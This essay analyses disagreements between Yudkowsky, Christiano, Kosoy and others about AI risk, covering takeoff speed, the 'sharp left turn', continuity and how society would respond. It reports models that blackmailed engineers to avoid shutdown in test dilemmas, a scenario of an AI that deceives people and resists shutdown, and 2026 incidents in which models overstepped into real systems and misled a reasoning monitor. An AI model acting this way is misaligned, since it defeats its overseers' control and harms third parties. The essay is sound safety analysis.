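Christiano first disagrees with how Yudkowsky uses item 3. He accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky switches between that claim and the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejects. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding AI systems that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. They can make progress on all of these without risking the world.

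Christiano finds alignment unusual because no one is forced to solve it. A company can build a valuable product and keep going without a solution. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder scientifically, so a large part of his worry is about how people will behave.

Yudkowsky puts the second claim a little differently. He writes in item 3 that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, and in item 13 he considers provoking later problems early, in the laboratory. For this to work, researchers would have to foresee all the really dangerous problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still hold in far more capable systems. His example of a late problem is an AI that pretends to be aligned. Christiano answers in disagreement 16 that researchers can study that problem in advance.

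Christiano and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how much of what researchers learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones. A slow takeoff gives researchers several extra years with weaker systems, which helps a lot if much of what they learn carries over and little if it doesn't. So the two could agree on how long takeoff will last and still disagree about how much safer that makes people.

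### How research works

Takeoff speed plays no part in disagreements 11 to 14. In disagreement 11, Christiano argues that Yudkowsky bases his confidence that alignment is hard largely on his own experience working on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that lets people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down. Researchers call this willingness to accept correction "corrigibility". Christiano doesn't think the failure is much evidence that alignment is hard, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve, and society has spent very little effort on alignment. He concludes that nobody yet knows how hard the problem is, that it could be very hard, and that people could fail even if it is easy.

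In disagreement 12, Christiano questions Yudkowsky's judgement of research more broadly. He cites Yudkowsky's incorrect prediction that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and his expectation that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry.

Disagreement 13 is partly a point of logic. To show that a line of research can't succeed, a critic has to rule out every version of it, including the ones that future researchers will think of. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often stops after finding a flaw in one version. He also thinks Yudkowsky readily assumes that a future AI will find some way around a safeguard, but doesn't give future researchers similar credit for finding a safeguard that works.

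Christiano's example in disagreement 14 is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. He agrees that it's hard and that many people are too optimistic about it. But he objects to Yudkowsky's certainty, which seems to him to come from general intuitions rather than knowledge of the field.

The risk could still be high even if Christiano is right on all four points. Kosoy recalls Yudkowsky's argument that if a rocket's designers overlook something important, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to turn out unusually efficient. A good future with AI may likewise be a narrow target, in which case ignorance is a reason to expect failure. Christiano would probably answer with disagreement 21, where he says that there are several separate hopes for alignment and that any of them might work out. Yudkowsky and Christiano seem to start from different assumptions about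 what happens when people don't know what they are doing. That alone could make their risk estimates very different, whatever the speed of takeoff.

### Checking what AI produces

In items 28 to 30, Yudkowsky argues that people can't foresee all the consequences of plans devised by something much smarter than they are. He concludes that if a plan is powerful enough to save the world, people can't safely check it before carrying it out. Christiano replies in disagreement 19 that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in virtually every field of research. If this is true of alignment research, people could use an AI's ideas without having to trust the AI.

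Kosoy agrees with Christiano on the general principle and thinks Yudkowsky fails to acknowledge it, but she expects that making such checks foolproof will be very difficult. The comparison with ordinary research is also weaker than it looks, because researchers rarely design their results to pass inspection and fail later, while a misaligned AI might. In a footnote to the same post, Christiano warns that an AI might tamper with sensors in ways that people couldn't recognise even if they examined its plans for a very long time. So he and Yudkowsky both think people can't check some outputs, but they disagree about whether those include the useful ones.

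### Kosoy's three sources of disagreement

Kosoy traces Christiano's disagreements to three sources. The first is takeoff speed, which she describes as upstream of several other disputes. The second is people's attitude to "prosaic" alignment, which means aligning AI that developers build with roughly today's methods. She calls the third the "metadebate": what standards of argument people should follow, and how much they should trust Yudkowsky's intuitions. She gives these examples of each:

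| Source | Disagreements | Also listed under another source |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 9, 10 |
| Attitude to prosaic alignment | 13, 14, 15, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 24 | 13, 14, 20 |
| Standards of debate | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 20, 22, 23, 26 | 9, 10, 13, 14, 20 |

Together these sources cover 23 of the 27 disagreements, leaving out numbers 3, 16, 25 and 27. Five of the 23 appear under two sources. The numbers omit another overlap, because Kosoy also mentions the ability to experiment, the subject of disagreement 1, as one of Christiano's reasons for optimism about prosaic alignment.

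Kosoy gives two reasons for thinking that views on takeoff speed shape other disagreements about AI risk. First, a slow takeoff gives researchers time to experiment. Second, in a fast takeoff, a single developer may reach transformative AI while nobody else is close. What that developer's AI does then decides the future, so it makes more sense to talk about pivotal acts.

Both reasons are sound, but the other disputes are not just consequences of speed. Several of Kosoy's doubts about prosaic alignment would remain in a slow takeoff. One is that training may produce an agent with goals that nobody specified. Another is that developers may give up on AI that imitates people, which some researchers hope will be safer, because it can't compete. Such an AI has to learn human spelling and style along with the facts, so it needs more resources than an AI that only has to get the answer right.

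Her own views are also a counterexample to the simplest takeoff explanation. She finds a fairly fast takeoff plausible because she thinks today's AI lacks several key properties of human thought and will gain them in spurts. But because those properties are still missing, she expects transformative AI to arrive later than either Christiano or Yudkowsky does. That later arrival and her hopes for her own research make her more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

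Kosoy named the two camps "Prosers" and "Poets". Her Poets tend to expect a fast takeoff, to be pessimistic, and to prefer solving problems on paper before they appear in real systems. She placed Yudkowsky among them, with reservations. He objected in a comment that he doesn't believe paper solutions will work. He also doesn't think researchers can adjust systems weak enough to be safe and rely on the behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. He tells humanity to "back off and augment", meaning that people should stop and make themselves more intelligent before continuing.

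This correction weakens the case that takeoff speed is Yudkowsky's main crux. A slower takeoff would give today's researchers more time and more weak systems to practise on, but he thinks the problem would still be too hard for them, and he wants more capable researchers. He said the task is "still impossibly hard" even with some safe attempts on weaker systems.

### How DeepMind's alignment team rated Yudkowsky's items

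In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI company DeepMind, published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight members of the team rated each of Yudkowsky's 43 items on a scale from agreement to disagreement. The group was small, and some rated one-sentence summaries while others looked at the original text. But they were professional alignment researchers who had all read the list.

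The team agreed most with nine items, including the claims that human level is nothing special (1), that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over (2), and that corrigibility conflicts with the single-minded pursuit of outcomes (23). It disagreed most with four: that a pivotal act is necessary (6), that people confuse two different approaches to alignment (24), that nobody can teach others to notice lethal problems (39), and that surviving worlds would have a plan by now (42). Its members were split on another sixteen.

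| Part of the list | Items that most divided the team |
|---|---|
| Strategy | People can't cooperate to avoid AGI (4); weak AI isn't enough (5); no weak AI can perform a pivotal act (7); a pivotal act requires dangerous AI (9) |
| From safe training to dangerous use | Some problems appear only above a certain level of intelligence (13); fast gains break many safeguards together (15) |
| Goals | Developers can't control a system's inner properties (17); capabilities generalize further than alignment (21); intelligence has a simple core but alignment doesn't (22) |
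| Understanding and checking | No output that people can check is powerful enough (30); imitating human language is insufficient or unsafe (32); AI thinks in alien concepts (33) |
| Other schemes | Several AIs can act as one (35) |
| State of the field | Researchers neglect the real problems (38); core researchers must be able to write such a list themselves (41); too few people understand the risks (43) |

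Only item 15 in this table is directly about takeoff speed. One team member agreed with it and expected both AI development and the world to become very crazy very fast once AI reaches human level. Another doubted that fast gains are likely but accepted that such gains would break safeguards. A third pointed out that fast progress need not be discontinuous.

Krakovna also drew seven cruxes from the divisive items. Whether capabilities will increase smoothly is one of them. The others are:

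- how powerful a system or plan has to be to save the world;
- whether global cooperation is so hard that it would need new technology from AGI;
- whether developers will know how capable their models are;
- whether AI becomes useful for alignment before it becomes good at deception;
- whether AI tends towards the single-minded pursuit of outcomes;
- how much extra it costs to build aligned AI.

In a review of the survey around the end of 2023, Krakovna said she had become more hopeful about global cooperation and noted some progress in measuring what models can do. Models' ability to deceive seemed to lag slightly behind their usefulness for alignment, and language models seemed less like single-minded planners than she had expected at their level of ability. These reasons for optimism had nothing to do with takeoff speed, though they predate the incidents that worried Christiano in 2026.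 She hadn't repeated the survey, but she thought the team's ratings probably still held or had shifted slightly towards disagreement with Yudkowsky.

The team also kept working on the claim in item 21, that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Krakovna's collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022) includes Ramana Kumar's post on this claim, from shortly before the survey, and an attempt to refine the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its alignment does not.

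### Why counting items misleads

Counting the items about speed gives different measures of its importance depending on who counts. Speed comes up in three of Yudkowsky's 43 items, or 7%. The first row of the subject table above contains four of Christiano's 27 disagreements, or 15%, while Kosoy assigns eight of the same 27 to takeoff speed, or 30%.

Editing alone can also change the count. MIRI later published an edition of Yudkowsky's list that stops numbering at 36 and puts the complaints about the field in ordinary prose. Items about the field went from 16% of the numbered list to none, although several of the complaints remain almost word for word. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, by another author, rearranges the points under headings such as why alignment is hard and what techniques exist, and none of the main headings is about speed.

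A count also gives every item the same weight. Yudkowsky attributes practically all of the danger to item 3, but someone could reject item 41, about who is able to write such a list, without changing their estimate of the risk. Christiano writes in disagreement 21 that most of the points on his list aren't part of his central hopes for alignment, so he could lose many of those arguments and remain about as optimistic. The DeepMind team had a similar problem. Members often agreed with an argument as stated but not with what Yudkowsky thought it implied about the risk, and Krakovna concluded that she should have asked for separate scores for the two.

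Many items also depend on one another. One DeepMind researcher accepted item 5 on the assumption that item 4 was true, and others accepted items 8 and 9 only if item 5 was true. Someone who came to believe that the world can cooperate to avoid AGI might therefore change their answers to all four items. Objections to items 6, 9, 11 and 30 likewise come from a dislike of the idea of a pivotal act, so a tally would count one belief four times.

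Christiano also took many of his topics from the text he was answering. He wrote about pivotal acts, evolution and the missing plan because Yudkowsky had, and he cites several of Yudkowsky's items by number. His footnote suggests what he might have written about otherwise. It lists ten difficulties from a report by the Alignment Research Center, which he founded. About half of them are missing from Yudkowsky's list, and Christiano considers that half more important, if anything.

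Yudkowsky was also writing for particular opponents. He takes it for granted that an AI can be highly intelligent whatever its goals are, and that most goals give it reasons to seek power. Many sceptics would dispute these assumptions, so the lists are a poor guide to what divides sceptics from everyone else. Neither list, for example, includes Gowers's early objection about desires.

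## Whether alignment holds when capabilities jump

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much of what people learn from weak AI will still hold for strong AI. The best-known argument that very little will hold starts from item 21 of Yudkowsky's list, where he claims that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He means that an AI in situations unlike those it was trained on will stay competent but may stop pursuing the goals its developers intended. Soares built this claim into the "sharp left turn" scenario in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022).

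Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue goals that the staff describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions well, so the company decides that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes good at things far outside its training. He expects such a system to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself. What it learned about avoiding wishful thinking still works in its new situation, but it is no longer willing to let people shut it down, and it starts deceiving them when that is useful.

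### Four premises, and which of them need speed

The argument's premise is that different abilities share a general core. Soares thinks that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, just as all sorts of counting problems obey the same laws of arithmetic. Humans did not evolve to build rockets, but their general reasoning took them to the Moon. Yudkowsky's explanation in *AGI Ruin* is that a false belief leads to a wrong prediction, and training then corrects whatever produced the error. None of this requires speed, since an AI could acquire the core over twenty years, regardless of what the economy was doing.

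Soares's argument also assumes that training finds this core abruptly. This is the only premise that requires a capability discontinuity, or something close to one. It does not require a fast economic takeoff, because the jump could happen before the system has earned anyone any money. It does not require an intelligence explosion either, since humans far outstrip other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Soares's main evidence is human evolution. He points out that people, with their machines, suddenly broke every animal record for speed, altitude and cargo. But he admits that he is summarising his view here and not really arguing for it.

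DeepMind's alignment team later suggested two ways an abrupt change might happen, without saying how likely they are. Many skills could improve steadily while one missing skill holds them all back. If the missing skill is an understanding of the AI's own situation, including how its training works, then gaining it could suddenly let the AI make much better use of everything else it knows. Or an AI with a permanent memory could accumulate knowledge until it passed a critical point, and alignment methods would appear to work until then.

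Soares also assumes that alignment has no comparable core. False beliefs lead an AI to make mistakes, but a wrong goal doesn't cause mistakes in training if it leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal. Evolution selected people's ancestors strictly for passing on their genes, yet when people became clever enough to understand this, they invented contraception. This premise doesn't depend on a fast takeoff or a jump in capabilities, and Christiano accepts part of it. In agreement 16 he writes that an AI's understanding of how the world works will be more robust than a learned habit such as being nice.

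Finally, the safety measures that worked earlier have to fail together. Soares expects this because almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being shut down, so better reasoning works against the habits developers trained into it. Yudkowsky predicts the same simultaneous failure in item 15.

Speed matters here only relative to how quickly people can respond. Suppose an AI will develop ten separate alignment failures as it improves, and its developers need three months to fix each one. They can keep up if the failures are spread over ten years, but if all ten appear within six months, they will have fixed only about two by then. This could happen without any discontinuity, however fast the economy grows.

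Yudkowsky's own example, human evolution, involves a long delay. He notes that the start of farming, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year burst of progress, did not immediately stop human behaviour from serving genetic fitness. That happened later, when new technology such as contraception arrived too quickly for natural selection to respond. AI developers can react much faster than natural selection, but the example suggests that a generally intelligent system may behave as intended for a long time before it stops. Such a delay fits poorly with Soares's claim that alignment fails just as capabilities leap forward.

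### How much of the argument survives without a jump

The DeepMind team restated the argument without requiring an abrupt change. In its version, an AI's abilities extend to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work fail during the transition, and people can't intervene. The abilities might also all arrive at the same time or in a sudden jump, which would make the situation more dangerous. People might fail to intervene because the change was too fast, because they weren't paying attention, or because they saw the problem but couldn't solve it in time.

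A team member later described the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader threat. The broader version still includes the claims that abilities extend widely and that people fail to intervene, but it doesn't require a jump in capabilities and probably needs only a weaker claim about alignment techniques.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, also thinks the danger is mostly independent of how sharply capabilities jump (*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, 2025). He is concerned about AI that can produce new ideas, judge which of them make sense, and keep building on the good ones. Such an AI would invent things its developers had never thought of, which would give it options its training didn't cover. Byrnes expects this to be a problem "however 'sharply'" the new abilities arise. He guesses that the transition will take longer than a single training run, maybe a couple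 of years, but that people will waste the time.

Byrnes also presents the opposite view, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, because it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be against making one. An AI that has learned human preferences may therefore be able to apply them to things that nobody can do yet. Byrnes accepts this for an AI that is robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient, but doubts that the motivation would survive repeated changes in the AI's ideas and options.

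Soares has less hope for alignment because almost nobody seems to be working on its central problems. In a follow-up post, he went through current research proposals to explain why he considers the sharp left turn neglected. He calls it a serious misconception that he finds alignment extraordinarily hard, and compares it to mastering other scientific fields. People will probably have to master it before they have spent much time with general AI, which makes it harder, but he writes that this alone would not undermine his hope. Some of his apparent pessimism about generalization is therefore pessimism about how researchers choose their work.

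### Christiano's replies

Christiano mainly disputes that the jump will be abrupt. In disagreement 9 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires one large transfer from low intelligence to high. Developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent, so its alignment has to survive many small steps. He thinks Yudkowsky is in effect predicting a large change in the nature of AI, and that this prediction is probably wrong and clearly overconfident.

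He is just as critical of sharp capability gains in disagreement 10, where he rejects Yudkowsky's arguments for them and says Yudkowsky applies the comparison with primate evolution poorly. He doubts hard thresholds even more than a fast takeoff, so he could come to expect a fast takeoff without expecting a sharp left turn.

In the milder Disagreement 8, Christiano thinks many of Yudkowsky's points about generalization are roughly right but too imprecise to support a conclusion several steps away. If someone gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the whole argument has only about a 41% chance. Two people can therefore find every premise plausible and still disagree greatly about the conclusion if one of them is nearly certain of each premise. Rejecting the argument doesn't rule out a catastrophe, since AI could cause one without a sharp left turn.

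Christiano compares AI training to animal breeding rather than evolution, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks that if people had been bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction, they would quite likely have those traits across the whole current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. He therefore thinks alignment could eventually fail, but expects this to happen much later, after AI has had plenty of time to help with the problem.

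Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) gives a more specific reason to distrust the evolutionary comparison. Pope argues that evolution was severely limited because almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died, and that progress sped up sharply when humans began passing on knowledge. He says AI developers don't have this flaw to fix, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model instead of millions of small ones. Byrnes answers that people also judge ideas and build on the good ones, and that AI that also learned to do this could still go through a major transition.

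Pope and Christiano make a good case against using evolution to predict a jump in capabilities. Even with continuous training, developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, because they can't let an AI try to kill people and then correct it, as Yudkowsky points out in item 10 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". Christiano has to hope that earlier systems were similar enough to the first dangerous one for the training to hold.

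### Kulveit on continuity

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues that people's intuitions about continuity lie behind most of these disputes and are one of the few main components underlying all disagreements about AI safety. These intuitions affect more than views on takeoff. People who expect jumps tend to divide AI into weak systems that are harmless but useless for alignment and strong systems that are useful but deadly. People who expect continuity also see systems in between, which can reason fairly generally but are still bad at planning a takeover.

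Systems of intermediate ability would give developers more than one try. In Kulveit's example, developers regularly test a model on tasks that invite deception. If ability grows continuously, at some point the model will try to deceive them and do it badly, because it will not go from hopeless at deception to unbeatable in a single training step. The developers can then study that model, use it to test their ideas, and show it to people who doubt the danger.

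Kulveit lists 13 of Yudkowsky's 43 items as ones where a discontinuity is the whole point or a significant part of the difficulty. Surprisingly, the list includes the need to succeed on the first critical try (3) and the claim that some problems appear only at dangerous levels of capability (13), but not the items on fast capability gains (15) or on capabilities generalizing further than alignment (21).

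A commenter on the post replies that several of the 13 are about the order of events. Yudkowsky claims in item 7, for instance, that AI becomes able to kill everyone before it becomes able to prevent others from building dangerous AI. Even if both abilities grew smoothly, the dangerous one could come first. The same applies to item 26 if people lose the ability to understand AI systems before those systems become dangerous.

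The commenter also asks whether continuity helps if an AI goes smoothly from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit thinks it does, because the world would probably have seen other fast learners by then, perhaps after a small disaster, and a sensible developer would have set up checks that stop the training at around human level. The commenter expects the real transition to take a year or two, but thinks people would waste that time because competition would prevent a pause. The commenter would view a thirty-year transition differently. Another commenter warns that an AI might pretend to have stopped improving.

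Kulveit is persuasive that continuity connects disputes that don't seem to be about speed, such as whether experiments on weak AI are worth much. He is less persuasive that it explains people's estimates of the risk. He has no data on how closely the various intuitions are correlated, only an impression that the correlation is strong. He also says that continuity does not imply safety, since people could end up powerless even if developers aligned each system almost perfectly. And the exchange about the 24 hours ended up being about how much time there would be and whether anybody would use it. Byrnes doesn't fit the pattern, since he expects a fairly gradual transition and is mostly pessimistic anyway.

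### Combining takeoff speed and generalization

Economic takeoff can be fast or slow, and generalization can be sharp or smooth, in any combination. In the table, a slow takeoff is one that passes Christiano's test. Generalization is sharp if an AI's abilities extend abruptly to new domains but its alignment doesn't extend with them. It is smooth if abilities extend gradually and alignment either keeps up or fails in small, visible ways first.

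| | Sharp generalization | Smooth generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Slow economic takeoff | AI doubles world output in four years, and businesses learn to trust it. Then a new model masters fields that nobody trained it for, and the obedience everyone relied on disappears. **Risk: high.** People have had years of warning about AI in general but none about this failure. | Over the same four years, each model is slightly more capable than the last. Models that lie clumsily appear before models that lie well, and developers learn from them. **Risk: lowest of the four.** Competition, neglect and a gradual loss of control are the main dangers left. |
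| Fast economic takeoff | AI takes over AI research inside one company. Within months a model can outwit everybody, and its safeguards fail together. Output explodes only after people have lost control. **Risk: highest of the four.** There is hardly any warning or time to respond. | AI takes over AI research, and output doubles in a year. Dozens of models follow one another, each much like the last, and AI does most of the safety checks. **Risk: in between, and very uncertain.** It depends on whether the checks keep up and small errors stay small. |

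These ratings follow from the arguments above, not from a forecast. They suggest that takeoff speed matters more if generalization is smooth, because what people learn in the extra years of a slower takeoff still applies to the next model. If generalization is sharp, the extra years help only if people spend them preparing for a failure they have never seen. So takeoff speed could be an important crux for Christiano and a minor one for Soares, even though they disagree about it.

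The four combinations are not equally likely. An AI that suddenly mastered every field of research could set off a fast takeoff, so anyone who expects sharp generalization has a reason to expect a fast takeoff too. If a survey found that pessimists expect a fast takeoff, that wouldn't show that takeoff speed is why they are pessimists, because their pessimism could come from expecting sharp generalization.

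### Experiments on alignment in new settings

Recent experiments test whether good behaviour carries over from one setting to another. In 2025 researchers put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Claude 4, Anthropic's leading model family at the time. They mainly blame a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats with users. Good behaviour in chats did not carry over well enough to the dilemmas, where the models acted on their own and used software tools.

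Researchers at Anthropic first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples in which an AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked best. They did as well as the largest set of test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also behaved better in a broader audit.

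OpenAI's researchers found that good behaviour could spread even further. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one with only the usual training on 44 of 53 other tests, and averaged nine percentage points higher across all 53. When the conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating at programming. The benefit disappeared when the researchers used the trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead.

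If alignment has a core, a model that does well on one alignment test should tend to do well on others. In the same study, the average correlation between tests across OpenAI's models was only 0.11. A single common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with the roughly 15–21% expected by chance. Today's models therefore seem to have a weak general tendency to behave well.

Anthropic researchers trained two models on documents describing different values, then gave both models identical examples of preferences about cheese. The models then applied different values to subjects such as art and transport. This supports Soares's point that good behaviour in training does not determine an AI's goals. It also suggests that developers may be able to determine those goals by other means, such as training on documents that describe the intended values.

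Pessimists can point to Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on lookalike dilemmas lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve results on separate audits. A company that looked only at the dilemmas would have been fooled much as OpenMind was. Moderates can reply that the audits revealed the problem and that a better method worked.

Both have a point, but the experiments mostly change the setting and leave the model about as capable as before, while Soares predicts a failure when capability rises. He wrote in 2022 that systems would do increasingly well on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, creating a false sense of security. He admits that this makes his view inconvenient to test. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. He might also change it if AI passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but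 he doesn't say which levels.

A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* complains that pessimists treat it as confirmation when an AI is hard to steer, but don't become more hopeful when the problem turns out to be easy to fix. The complaint is fair in this case, because anyone who took the blackmail as evidence that alignment generalizes badly should take the easy fix as some evidence against that.

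### Evidence from the 2026 incidents

Real failures have involved more capable models and less controlled conditions. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to complete the task. Its pre-release audits had not revealed how serious the problem was.

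This seems to count against relying on testing, because the audits had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. One result also resembles, on a small scale, the premise that safeguards fail together. Anthropic found that a new kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because it too would have been misled by the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards that block dangerous actions as they happen would have stopped that incident.

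In other respects the incidents fit gradual change better than a sharp left turn. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both failings in earlier models. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no attempts to hide anything and no coordination between models. When it recreated the worst incident as a simulation, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always correctly stated first that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do in a real one. It also found that this kind of biased reasoning has generally become less common in its released models, though the model in the worst incident was an exception.

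A steady decline in a known fault as models become more capable is the opposite of what a sharp left turn would look like, but Soares would not expect the decline to last through one. The incidents are better evidence about Kulveit's argument. Milder versions of the failure appeared first, as he would predict, and Anthropic published descriptions of them, but its tests still did not show how serious the problem had become. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended.

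## Whether society would respond well enough

A setup mistake let Anthropic's models reach real systems, and preventing such mistakes takes competent organisations as well as good alignment research. Civilizational adequacy is how competently developers, governments and the public would respond to the danger from AI. It has four main parts:

- whether developers are cautious enough to delay or abandon a system that might be dangerous;
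- whether governments understand the problem and can act in time;
- whether rival companies and states can agree on limits and keep to them;
- whether people learn from early failures and fix the causes.

A society can be good at some of these and bad at others. For instance, every company might be careful by its own standards and still hurry because it expects its rivals to.

### Yudkowsky on inadequate institutions

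Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* argues that a society full of intelligent people can leave an obvious problem unsolved for any of three reasons. The people who could solve it may gain nothing by doing so, the people in charge may be unable to tell which experts to believe, or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve by acting alone. All three could apply to AI, but the last is the most familiar. A company that slows down by itself loses ground to its competitors, even if all of them would prefer a slower race.

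Later that year, Yudkowsky described what a competent AI project would need in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He began by observing that people are slow to give up old methods when they face a new kind of problem. His example was Luigi Cadorna, an Italian general in the First World War who lost hundreds of thousands of men in frontal assaults on trenches defended by barbed wire and machine guns. The six dimensions are trustworthy command, secrecy about research, strong security, a commitment to the common good, the right way of thinking about alignment, and enough resources. A project could have or lack any of these whether takeoff lasts one year or ten, although a fast takeoff would leave less time to acquire them.

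### How much Christiano agrees

In 2022 Christiano was nearly as gloomy about society as Yudkowsky. In agreement 3 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that even if people agreed that powerful AI was risky, there is a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. He considers it wishful thinking to answer a catastrophe story with "we wouldn't let that happen", because humanity can fail at very basic challenges, especially new ones.

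In agreement 12, Christiano calls the most obvious response, not building powerful AI, a difficult policy problem because it requires a kind of cooperation between states that has often failed even when the stakes were unambiguous and countries had much less to gain by defecting. In agreement 13, he says he wouldn't necessarily expect humanity to rise to the challenge when the stakes of a new problem are very large. He was 50-50 about this in 2019, and COVID lowered his confidence further.

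He gives no new number and doesn't say which part of the pandemic changed his mind. COVID is mixed evidence, since scientists developed vaccines in under a year while many governments handled the outbreak badly. But a pandemic was a familiar kind of threat that governments had planned for, so it should have been easier to handle than AI.

These views make it unlikely that Christiano is less worried than Yudkowsky because he trusts society more. In 2023, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover at 22%. If he gives humanity at most a 50% chance of rising to the challenge, his estimate of the risk after a poor response could be at most 44%, even if he thought a good response would rule out a takeover. On the same assumption about society, Yudkowsky's 99.5% would require a risk of at least 99% after a poor response. The numbers come from different years and don't measure quite the same things,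 but they suggest that the two disagree less about whether society will respond badly than about whether a bad response would be fatal.

Yudkowsky has similarly attributed his grim outlook mainly to technical difficulties rather than social ones. When an anonymous participant asked him about this in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that everybody would still die even if the social situation were vastly better. He argued that a handful of cooperating projects couldn't stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later, and that a handful of major governments couldn't either unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

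This is an odd reason to call the difficulties technical, because stopping other people from building AGI is a social problem. He presumably means that no project will have an AI that is both safe and strong enough to stop them. Somewhat better institutions wouldn't change his estimate, but his answer leaves open the possibility that a worldwide halt would, if governments were prepared to enforce it. He now campaigns for a shutdown.

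### How strongly governments would react

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how governments would respond. Many of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts involve an AI company gaining overwhelming power and using it for one limited purpose, such as restricting access to powerful computers. In disagreement 6, Christiano objects that the same power would let the company dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates both the difficulty of a secret takeover by a developer and how forcefully and competently states would react to the prospect of one. He also thinks such a plan is more toxic than Yudkowsky realises.

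He is also more hopeful than Yudkowsky about ordinary politics. He accepts that persuading governments to adopt such restrictions would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives survival. He argues that preferring a pivotal act would require extreme confidence about the details of policy, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify that confidence.

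This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because Yudkowsky's probability of survival is so low. If policy change had a 10% chance of succeeding and always prevented catastrophe when it did, his estimate of the risk would fall from 99.5% to about 90%. Policy change would have to succeed about 80% of the time to bring his estimate down to 20%, which is too often to count as an unusual success. Disagreement 6 can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the two men's estimates.

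Governments may also respond better to some threats than to others. A company that tries to seize power threatens people who already hold power and know how to defend it. A model that might be misaligned is harder to act against, because the evidence is technical and the company that built the model will dispute it. Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that a pivotal act would work, but a weaker reason to expect good regulation.

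### Whether a slow takeoff brings a better response

Extra time helps only if people use it. If takeoff lasts ten years but developers spend 1% of their research effort on alignment, they will do the equivalent of about five weeks of full-time alignment work. If takeoff lasted one year and they spent 30%, they would do three times as much. Christiano points out that nothing forces companies to solve alignment, which suggests they might well spend little effort on it.

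A prepared society might survive a fast takeoff. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines people receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that actually work. He thinks they could then probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, so even he thinks a short time could be enough for people who already knew what to do. Researchers could work out some of the textbook's contents before takeoff begins if society funded the work and developers waited for the results.

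Governments could also agree in advance when to halt training, and enforce the halt before a takeoff gets far. The speed of takeoff would then depend on society's response, so someone might expect a slow takeoff because they trust governments.

The argument that a slow takeoff leads to a better response assumes that a slow takeoff would produce warnings and that society would respond to them. Christiano's alternative to pivotal acts relies partly on this argument. He writes in disagreement 5 that aligned AI could help by convincingly demonstrating the danger from unaligned AI, but a very fast takeoff might leave no time for that.

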